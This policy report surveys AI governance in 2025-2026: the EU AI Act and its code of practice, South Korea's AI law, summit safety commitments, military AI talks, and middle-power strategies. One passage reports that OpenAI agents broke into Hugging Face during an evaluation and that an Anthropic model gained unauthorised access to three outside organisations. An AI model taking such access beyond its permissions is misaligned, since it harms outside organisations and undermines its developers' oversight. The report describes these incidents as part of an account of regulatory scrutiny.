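Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in summer 2026, moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028. The requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

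The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks that the Act regulates too much and that the amendment changed little of substance. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) she argues that Brussels only bought itself more time. The delay can also be criticised from the opposite side, because a company that had prepared for August 2026 lost part of its advantage over one that had waited.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, also on schedule. The postponement therefore helped makers of hiring software and medical devices much more than it helped OpenAI or Anthropic as model developers.

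### The code of practice and its signatories

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, researchers and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American chip rule of 2025.

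A developer of such a model must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. The developer must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation, and in most cases must use independent outside evaluators. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

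Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as did Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

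In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers, two months after the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had listed it. OpenAI had made the opposite change that April, before the code was final, when it removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks as potentially severe risks. Google attributed its change to its own research, so the timing is consistent with the code's influence but doesn't prove it.

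The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

By October the EU AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the questioning as a first test of the law. Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient, according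 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

That judgement is the clearest sign that the law requires more than the companies would volunteer. In November the Commission asked for further details, including how many incidents had happened, how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' answers are not public.

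Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that it regulates models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agents were taking part in the company's own evaluation. If that reading prevails, the law will be weakest before a model's release, when its developer can most easily change or cancel it.

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate models, order their removal from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups urged the Office to use all of these powers. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers report about their own models, so the EU needs staff who can check figures such as training compute and test results.

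A company can also keep a product out of Europe instead of changing it. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models did not let individuals and companies based in the EU use them, although Europeans could still use products built on the models elsewhere. The threat of losing access to the European market is weaker against a company that gives its model away than against one that earns a lot of money in Europe.

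### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label its output. They have extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care, energy and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for responding to safety incidents. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must name a local representative.

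The law puts little pressure on frontier developers. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. The compute threshold is ten times the European one and comes with other conditions. Officials reportedly said at the start that no existing model met all the criteria. No frontier developer is publicly known to have changed a model because of the Act.

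The requirement for a local representative may be more useful than the fine because it gives Korean officials someone to question after an incident, without relying on a company's goodwill or on Washington. South Korea could raise the fine or lower the threshold later without starting again, but a much tougher law would also burden the Korean companies that the government is paying to catch up.

### From Seoul to published safety frameworks

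Britain started the series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and held the next one jointly with South Korea in May 2024. In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to define in it the level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

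Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by the end of 2025, by METR's count.

| When the framework appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| After it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Not on METR's list at the end of 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

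The middle row is the best evidence that a summit changed what developers did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is hard to explain without the promise made in Seoul. They might have published something eventually, but the promise probably made them do it sooner. Google's framework is a doubtful case because it appeared four days before the Seoul summit, when the company must have known what was coming.

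Publishing a framework does not ensure that a company will follow it. The companies set their own thresholds, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, and can rewrite the text. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Eight signatories, including Mistral and Samsung, were missing from METR's list, and the host governments imposed no penalty.

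The summits also influenced American law. At Bletchley, governments backed an international scientific report on AI safety, and Britain provided its secretariat. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), its reporting rules drew partly on the international report. They also drew on a report that California had commissioned. A text that middle powers helped to produce therefore contributed to binding rules in the state where most frontier developers are based, and Britain didn't have to bargain with Washington.

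### Answers to the Hiroshima Process

Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has run a scheme that publishes organisations' answers to a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents.

Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Japanese companies such as NEC and NTT, which do not build frontier models, and a preparatory school. Meta and xAI did not take part. Nobody audits the answers. The companies had to organise information in a form outsiders can compare, but much of it was already in their model reports and safety policies.

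Government interest has been uneven. Officials updated the questions in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, to draw on more sources of data and encourage the use of common categories for incidents. A month later, G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted in Evian. Developers risk very little by ignoring the scheme if the leaders pay it no attention.

### New Delhi and Geneva

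India hosted the next summit in the series in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi text dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and imposed no binding duties.

American and Indian developers also made voluntary commitments there to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people used their models in 2025, so the first commitment required little new from them. The second would be more valuable to India if companies tested in languages they now neglect, but the commitments set no minimum number of languages and no deadline like the one from Seoul.

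Separately, all 193 United Nations member states met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with companies, researchers and civil society. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This limits how far governments can press developers, because many governments put gaining access to AI ahead of restraining it.

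A panel of 40 scientists, chaired by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report in Geneva. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and that reliable methods of control lagged behind. It warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

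The Geneva meeting produced no commitment from a frontier developer, but it gave countries without an institute of their own a shared account of the risks and a place in the discussions. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in the July dialogue saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the debate. The panel has a three-year term, but the UN has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue.

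The week's other initiative, the AI for Good Global Commission, includes leaders of countries such as Estonia, Rwanda and Singapore, and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is internet access for the 2.2 billion people who lack it. Developers gave up nothing by joining, though members may raise safety later.

### Whether firms sign only what they already do

Sceptics argue that companies accept the rules that match their existing practice and refuse the others, and much of the record supports them. Three of the most advanced developers had safety frameworks by the time governments asked for them, and Anthropic's ISO certificate covered policies it already had. Meta objected to the European code and didn't sign it. A list of signatories can therefore look like success even when none of them has changed its practice.

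Companies also have their own reasons to want common rules. At the G7 summit in Evian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over regulation, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for cooperation. *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit* (Nusca, 2026) noted that all three companies would gain from stability while selling to the same governments. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than seven, and rules that match the leading companies' existing practices mostly burden their smaller competitors.

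The argument is weaker for companies that had done less before Seoul. Meta had no framework then and published one by the deadline. Its refusal to sign the European code a few months later shows that it did not accept every commitment it was offered. Naver, Cohere and G42 also published frameworks, which extended the practice to developers in South Korea, Canada and the UAE.

A promise to continue an existing practice can also be useful because it makes the practice harder to abandon, though how much harder depends on the type of commitment. OpenAI could loosen its voluntary framework in 2025 by editing a document, and a company can drop an ISO certificate by not renewing it. A company that leaves the European code is still bound by the Act and still has to satisfy a regulator that can fine it.

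The sceptics' argument applies least to laws with a regulator that is prepared to act. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 after Italy restricted it, and in 2026 the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions that went beyond what they had offered. But the EU has a market of about 450 million people to back these powers, and even so the Office has yet to publicly order a change to a frontier model. South Korea has the same kind of law but a far smaller market.

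## Rules for military AI

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, and the civilian AI summits mostly left them out, so governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. Countries outside AUKUS and the Five Eyes have organised most of these meetings. In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Austria has led the effort at the United Nations to regulate autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention.

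The host of a summit shapes the agenda and writes the first draft of the text, and it pays only for a conference and some diplomats. A country without frontier models or a large army can do this as well as the United States can, and rivals may find a smaller host easier to accept. In 2023, China endorsed the text of the Dutch summit but not the one that Washington drafted.

These countries also expect to face AI weapons that others design. This explains Austria's position well, since it is outside NATO and builds few such weapons, but South Korea's less well, because Samsung developed an armed sentry gun for the border with North Korea in the 2000s. The Dutch and South Koreans have used REAIM to seek guidance that armies like their own could adopt, whereas Austria wants a treaty.

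### The REAIM summits

The Call to Action from the Hague summit of February 2023 invited governments to write national strategies for military AI and affirmed that humans remain responsible for its use. The Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit of September 2024 went further, calling for appropriate human involvement in the use of force and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

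Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Its Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) is the most practical of the three. It asks governments to put testing requirements into their doctrine and procurement rules, and to tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. It also asks for risk assessments before deployment, records that investigators can follow after an incident, and a national official responsible for military AI. Software that helps commanders decide should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". But each government judges for itself how much human involvement is appropriate, and many of the requests begin with "consider", "encourage" or "promote".

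| Text | Date | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, drafted by the US | November 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The REAIM counts for The Hague and Seoul come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and Spain's foreign ministry now lists 45 in its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

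Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that several delegates blamed the smaller number of signatories on tension between the United States and Europe, which made some governments wary of signing joint texts. Australia and Britain signed without the United States, their AUKUS partner, and Canada, Japan and South Korea also signed. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 are on the Spanish list. Poland and the three Baltic states are not, although all four border Russia and would have good reason to care how armies use AI. Ukraine, which depends on drones more than almost any other country, did sign, probably because the text would not stop it from using them.

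The summit also left out most of the advice of REAIM's own Global Commission, an expert group that reported in September 2025. RSIS finds two of the commission's five main recommendations in the Pathways. The three missing recommendations were a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks, and a network of experts to help countries with less capacity.

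The Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 that humans would control any decision to use theirs, but they resist having others demand it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Britain, France, the United States and Russia voted against.

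It is unclear whether there will be a fourth summit. RSIS thinks middle powers can keep REAIM going without the superpowers, but another summit should work on putting the existing texts into practice instead of writing a new one.

### The American declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. It revised the text after consulting other governments and opened it for endorsement in November 2023. Endorsers say they will review the legality of AI weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train the people who use them, test them throughout their working lives, and keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves unexpectedly.

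Much of this was already Pentagon policy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. Allies that joined the declaration could comment on it, but they were mostly accepting rules the United States had written for itself. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal later helped lead working groups on how armies should apply the declaration, which gave them more influence than they had during the drafting.

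The February 2023 version of the US declaration on military AI promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the November version dropped the promise. Ten months later, the Seoul summit put a similar sentence in its Blueprint, which the United States endorsed. South Korea, a middle power, therefore got American support for a commitment that Washington had removed from its own text, although American policy already followed it.

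### The Geneva talks and Austria's resolutions

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 countries have joined. Its protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up an expert group that began work in 2017. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

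Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement as early as 2018, without success. In 2023 the members gave the expert group the more limited task of drafting elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This let governments discuss the content without first settling whether it would be legally binding.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description covers some missile-defence guns that have protected ships for decades. Supporters of a treaty therefore favour a two-tier approach that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate.

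Austria meanwhile took the subject to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. It introduced the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna that drew people from more than 140 countries. The second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). That resolution set up talks in New York open to every UN member, and 96 states attended in May 2025.

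The third UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The number of votes in favour hardly changed, but the United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, now voted against, as did Israel and Russia. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and Switzerland among the sponsors. Belgium was the only NATO member on the list, and neither the Netherlands nor South Korea was on it. The campaigners complained that the resolution merely encouraged further exchanges, which partly explains how Austria kept its large majority. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour of the 2026 resolution.

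The expert group finished its elements on 5 September 2026 under a Dutch chairman. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that all 128 countries accepted the text, and that campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, even where they used the word "must".

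### The agreement of 21 November 2026

Governments met in Geneva for the CCW's review conference on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

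Russia blocked the formal opening of the conference over the EU's right to speak, so delegates worked informally all week. According to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), states negotiated through the night and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

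Julien Thöni, the conference's Swiss president, told reporters that some countries had also objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In the next stage, he expects countries to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which governments could regulate. In Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International thought it only postponed the problem by two years.

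The members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument and not just its elements, so Deen's headline goes too far in calling the talks a dead end. But the members have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can block it at any point before 2028.

### Doctrine, procurement and testing inside the pacts

No AUKUS or NATO government is publicly known to have changed its military doctrine, purchasing rules or test procedures because of a REAIM text or the Geneva talks. Their published policies do resemble the texts, but most of them are older:

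| Document | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, updated January 2023 | Requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use |
| NATO's AI strategy | October 2021 | Sets six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability |
| Britain's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* | June 2022 | Sets ethical principles for military AI |
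| Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence* | November 2024 | Turns those principles into instructions for buying, testing and using AI |

The last of these is the most likely to show a summit's influence, since it appeared two months after the Seoul summit and covers testing in detail. But it was written to carry out Britain's 2022 policy, and a document of that length would have taken longer than two months to prepare. It also required parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers for responsible AI well before the A Coruña text recommended a similar national official. The evidence suggests that ideas have mostly moved from national policy into the summits.

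American procurement has moved in the other direction. In January 2026, a month before A Coruña, a strategy memo from Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered officials to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. When Anthropic refused to give up its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The United States had endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts and written the Political Declaration, but none of these documents prevented these moves or gave an ally grounds for a formal complaint.

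AUKUS is a harder test of the A Coruña commitments. Its drone trials in 2023 and 2024 retrained recognition models in the field, and in one case in flight. The Pathways asks governments to use systems only as tested and validated, but a model retrained in flight is no longer exactly the one engineers tested on the ground. Australia and Britain could meet this requirement by approving the retraining method in advance and checking each new version automatically, but the three governments have not published a procedure for this. The first deliveries of AUKUS equipment for underwater drones, due from 2027, will show whether Australia and Britain, which endorsed the Pathways, write its testing rules into a project they share with the United States, which declined to sign.

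The texts may matter more to countries outside the pacts. Ghana, Kenya and Senegal endorsed the Pathways, and a defence ministry with no AI policy can use the document's list of legal reviews, test records and training as a first draft. Evidence that any of the three has done so would be easier to find than evidence that the texts changed the Pentagon's thinking.

### Wide texts or binding ones

Defenders of broad but weak agreements point to the war in Ukraine, where Hegseth said in July 2025 that drones had caused most of that year's casualties. They argue that armies that see such results won't accept legal limits now, so a treaty would mainly bind countries that don't have the weapons. A voluntary text can include the armies that do, give officers and engineers from different countries common terms for testing and accountability, and be revised quickly. But countries can leave as easily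 as they join. The United States dropped out of REAIM by not signing the third text and faced no visible consequences.

The case for a binding treaty among fewer countries rests largely on the bans on landmines and cluster bombs. When the CCW failed to ban mines in the 1990s, Canada took the negotiations outside it, and Austria prepared the first drafts of what became the 1997 treaty. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but a treaty can still affect a company whose government rejects it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, citing falling orders and difficulty getting approval for foreign sales.

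Recent events have weakened that case. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons are also harder to police than landmines. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove that requirement. Treaty members would have to rely on test records and software logs, which armies are reluctant to share.

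Some of the CCW's protocols are binding and widely accepted. The United States, Russia and China have all agreed to its limits on mines and incendiary weapons and its 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. But they had little use for such lasers, and armies value autonomous weapons far more. A ban is most likely to succeed by 2028 if it is narrow, perhaps covering only weapons that no commander can predict or control, because generals don't want those.

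If the Geneva talks fail, supporters of a treaty could copy Norway's process or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Rauf thinks these supporters are increasingly willing to leave the CCW. Such a treaty would have more effect if it banned the supply of parts as well as the weapons, and if countries that make sensors, chips and drone components joined. South Korea and the Netherlands would be among the most useful members, but neither was one of the seven countries that asked for negotiations in November.

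## Proposals for joint action and their critics

Mark Carney wants middle powers to cooperate on technology much as Canada did on landmines, with whichever governments are willing. At Davos in January 2026 he urged them to build "coalitions that work", choosing partners issue by issue. CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, connects this approach with Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister after the Cold War, when the countries that formed such coalitions dependably supported American leadership. Carney's coalitions, by contrast, would partly protect their members from the United States.

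Carney's supporters disagree about what an AI coalition should do. Some want it to bargain for access, and others want it to build a frontier model. Another group doubts that middle powers should oppose Washington, and would tie those countries' industries so closely to American laboratories that cutting off access would hurt both sides.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the right strategy depends on how fast the best models improve and how large the frontier premium becomes, neither of which anyone can forecast well. These two variables give four scenarios. The strategy below for Chokepoint World is theirs, and the other three are inferred from the variables.

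| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs, so that it hesitates to cut the country off |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around cheap models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify as a trusted user, for example through strict security |
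| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put AI to use more widely and skilfully than competitors |

In Chokepoint World, AI models acquire cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and American security agencies press to limit access to the models. Allies lobby for special access for their government agencies, while the public gets much less. The Carnegie paper describes the restrictions of June 2026 as the beginnings of such a regime.

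They favour chokepoints because these are useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. If open models stay close to the frontier, a country that owns a chokepoint still earns money from exports and can bargain over tariffs. If open models fall far behind, Washington has a reason to keep that country supplied. A national model, by contrast, compares best with frontier models when they are only slightly better than open ones, and a country could then download a good open model for free.

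The difficulty with this advice is how long it takes to follow. Carnegie's own example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and needed more than three decades to lead in the most advanced chips. Bennett School (2026), a Cambridge policy institute, describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Even if the plan succeeds, buyers could replace a supplier with 8% of the market. If AI progresses quickly, a country that starts now would probably be too late, so the advice mainly helps countries that already hold a strong position, such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Others could host data centres, which take only a few years to build.

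RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle and great powers will grow, but that the leading powers will keep depending on other countries' resources. Marks is more hopeful in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, a reply to Michael Beckley, an American political scientist who is sceptical of middle-power autonomy. He predicts a "slowly thickening lattice of chokepoints" in middle powers' hands. He still considers the United States the better long-term partner, but thinks Washington should ask why so many countries now want more independence.

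### Bargaining as a group

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for sovereign AI strategies, while accepting that complete independence is out of reach. It also acknowledges that alignment with a superpower lets a junior partner get advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, and says this can be the most rational choice for a country with an acute security threat or few engineers. However, the junior partner has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to accept standards it dislikes.

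Cooperation is supposed to improve these terms. Brookings argues that countries drift into Pax Silica because they lack a framework of their own, and sees industrial AI as their best opportunity. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise other middle powers, which increasingly see the need to cooperate. Britain has relevant experience from its safety institute, but the institute lost its early access to American models for several weeks that autumn, so Britain would be organising from a fairly weak position.

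The best argument for pooling is that middle powers are strong in different things. Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *The promise of a middle-power alliance*, argue that a united alliance would have considerable leverage because each member has outsize influence in its own field. After the June cut-off, Judith Dada sketched such an alliance in The Economist. *The Future’s Not Set*, an essay on Substack, lists the contributions she had in mind:

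- lithography machines from the Netherlands
- high-bandwidth memory from South Korea
- other chipmaking equipment from Japan
- energy from Canada and Norway
- industrial data from Germany
- talent and security expertise from Britain

A coalition of middle powers would use their combined leverage to negotiate for access to American frontier models. Any one country would suffer badly if Washington retaliated, but together they could hold out longer. *The Future's Not Set* adds that nobody has yet tried to form a true coalition of this kind, and that it would be hard to build.

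Dada's plan would fix part of the problem with a Dutch threat, because South Korea would be a partner instead of a victim. But the plan leaves out Taiwan, the other main victim. South Korea would also carry most of the risk, because its memory chips are the coalition's strongest threat.

The partners could afford to compensate South Korea. A complete halt to its memory exports would cost about $43 billion a year, by the estimate given earlier, or roughly 0.2% of the seven countries' combined annual output. But compensation would not replace American troops in South Korea, and parliaments such as Germany's and Canada's would have to approve the money before the dispute began.

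Two other proposals give Washington little reason to object. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada, each too small alone, should combine expertise, money and standards to put AI into practical use. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from past cyber crises, which middle powers handled better together than apart. Neither would restore access to a withdrawn model, but countries that shared warnings and repairs would suffer less from the loss.

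### A jointly built frontier model

Middle powers that owned a model together would not need to ask for access. Germany's federal innovation agency, SPRIND, launched its Next Frontier AI Initiative in December 2025, arguing that Europe will become more dependent unless it trains its own models. SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) maintains that Europe has the talent but almost no home-grown frontier laboratories.

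Sharing a model makes economic sense because nearly all the cost goes into developing it, and another country can then copy it almost for free. Joint ownership would also protect member countries if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, which no arrangement with Washington could do.

The main objection is the price. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026), economics columnist Soumaya Keynes suggests that an EU effort costing roughly €800 billion over three years is unrealistic. Only one of the 64 top language models is European. The effort would cost about €267 billion a year, more than the EU's entire annual budget, and the total is nearly 27 times the €30 billion of public and private money expected for the gigafactories.

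The sum is conceivable, since South Korean companies plan to invest a similar amount in data centres over a longer period. But they expect established laboratories to rent much of the capacity, while a joint model would have to win its customers from those laboratories. A cheaper joint model is possible, as Motif showed in South Korea, but it would probably fall well short of the frontier.

Governments would also have to agree on where to put the chips. The EU has already promised up to seven gigafactories, and every government that helps to pay will want one, but a training run works best with its chips at one site or a few closely connected sites. The chips would be American wherever they were installed, so the venture would still need the US government to approve it, or at least not to object.

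Keynes thinks Europe is already profiting from AI in another way. Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43% higher than a year earlier, helped by ASML.

### Integration with American laboratories

Anton Leicht, a researcher who has written for Carnegie, thinks middle powers should work with the American laboratories. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Their argument assumes that the models remain available. That assumption looked safer in February, when they published the paper, than it did in June.

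In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that trade is enough protection while AI remains mostly civilian, but that countries will need strategic leverage as its security uses grow. He estimates that open models lag the best systems by about four months and expects the gap to widen as developers restrict access to those systems.

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes that allies gain leverage over American AI through manufacturing. American laboratories would supply the models, and allies would supply industrial data, engineering knowledge and manufacturing capacity. Governments would encourage joint ventures between the two with subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. In passages quoted in Caffarra's (2026) reply, Leicht says that allies would share in the growth and "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". He no longer thinks that hosting data centres is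 a sufficient strategy. A data centre can be rented to any customer, but a model adapted to a German machine maker's production line is hard for either side to replace, so both would have a reason to keep the bargain.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht called the aim "alliance-wide supply-chain integration", in which the United States and the middle powers each do what they are good at. He admitted that many forces pull countries towards a worse outcome. His interviewer pointed out that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have an obvious part to play, but most other countries do not.

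Forethought, a research organisation, suggests three ways to secure access:

- A country can host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access.
- It can use frontier AI so heavily that cutting it off would cost the developer a great deal.
- It can buy shares in the developers once they go public.

Forethought argues that foreign data centres would also strengthen the laboratories against their own government. But a developer can guarantee only what its government allows, so a contract would not have protected a French hospital from the June order. Buying shares is the weakest of the three options, because a small shareholder has no say in export controls. Heavy use offers more protection, since angry customers lobby Washington. But it also makes a cut-off more painful for the country.

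### Caffarra's objections

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, has made the sharpest criticism of Leicht's plan. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that the plan would merely move European dependence from the cloud into the factory. She also rejects the term "middle power", which she thinks casts Europe as a supplicant before bargaining starts. She wants Europe to build its own technology stack.

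A month later Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, disputed three assumptions behind the plan. She argues that Europe would give up more than industrial assets in exchange for computing, because the model would also take in a company's processes, prices, customer contracts and correspondence. Europe would not get a fair share of the profits, because these go to the side with better alternatives, and a factory built around one model soon has none. A contract would not protect Europe either, since contracts rarely hold as circumstances change. She cites app stores as a precedent, since they needed developers in theory but had two million apps to choose from.

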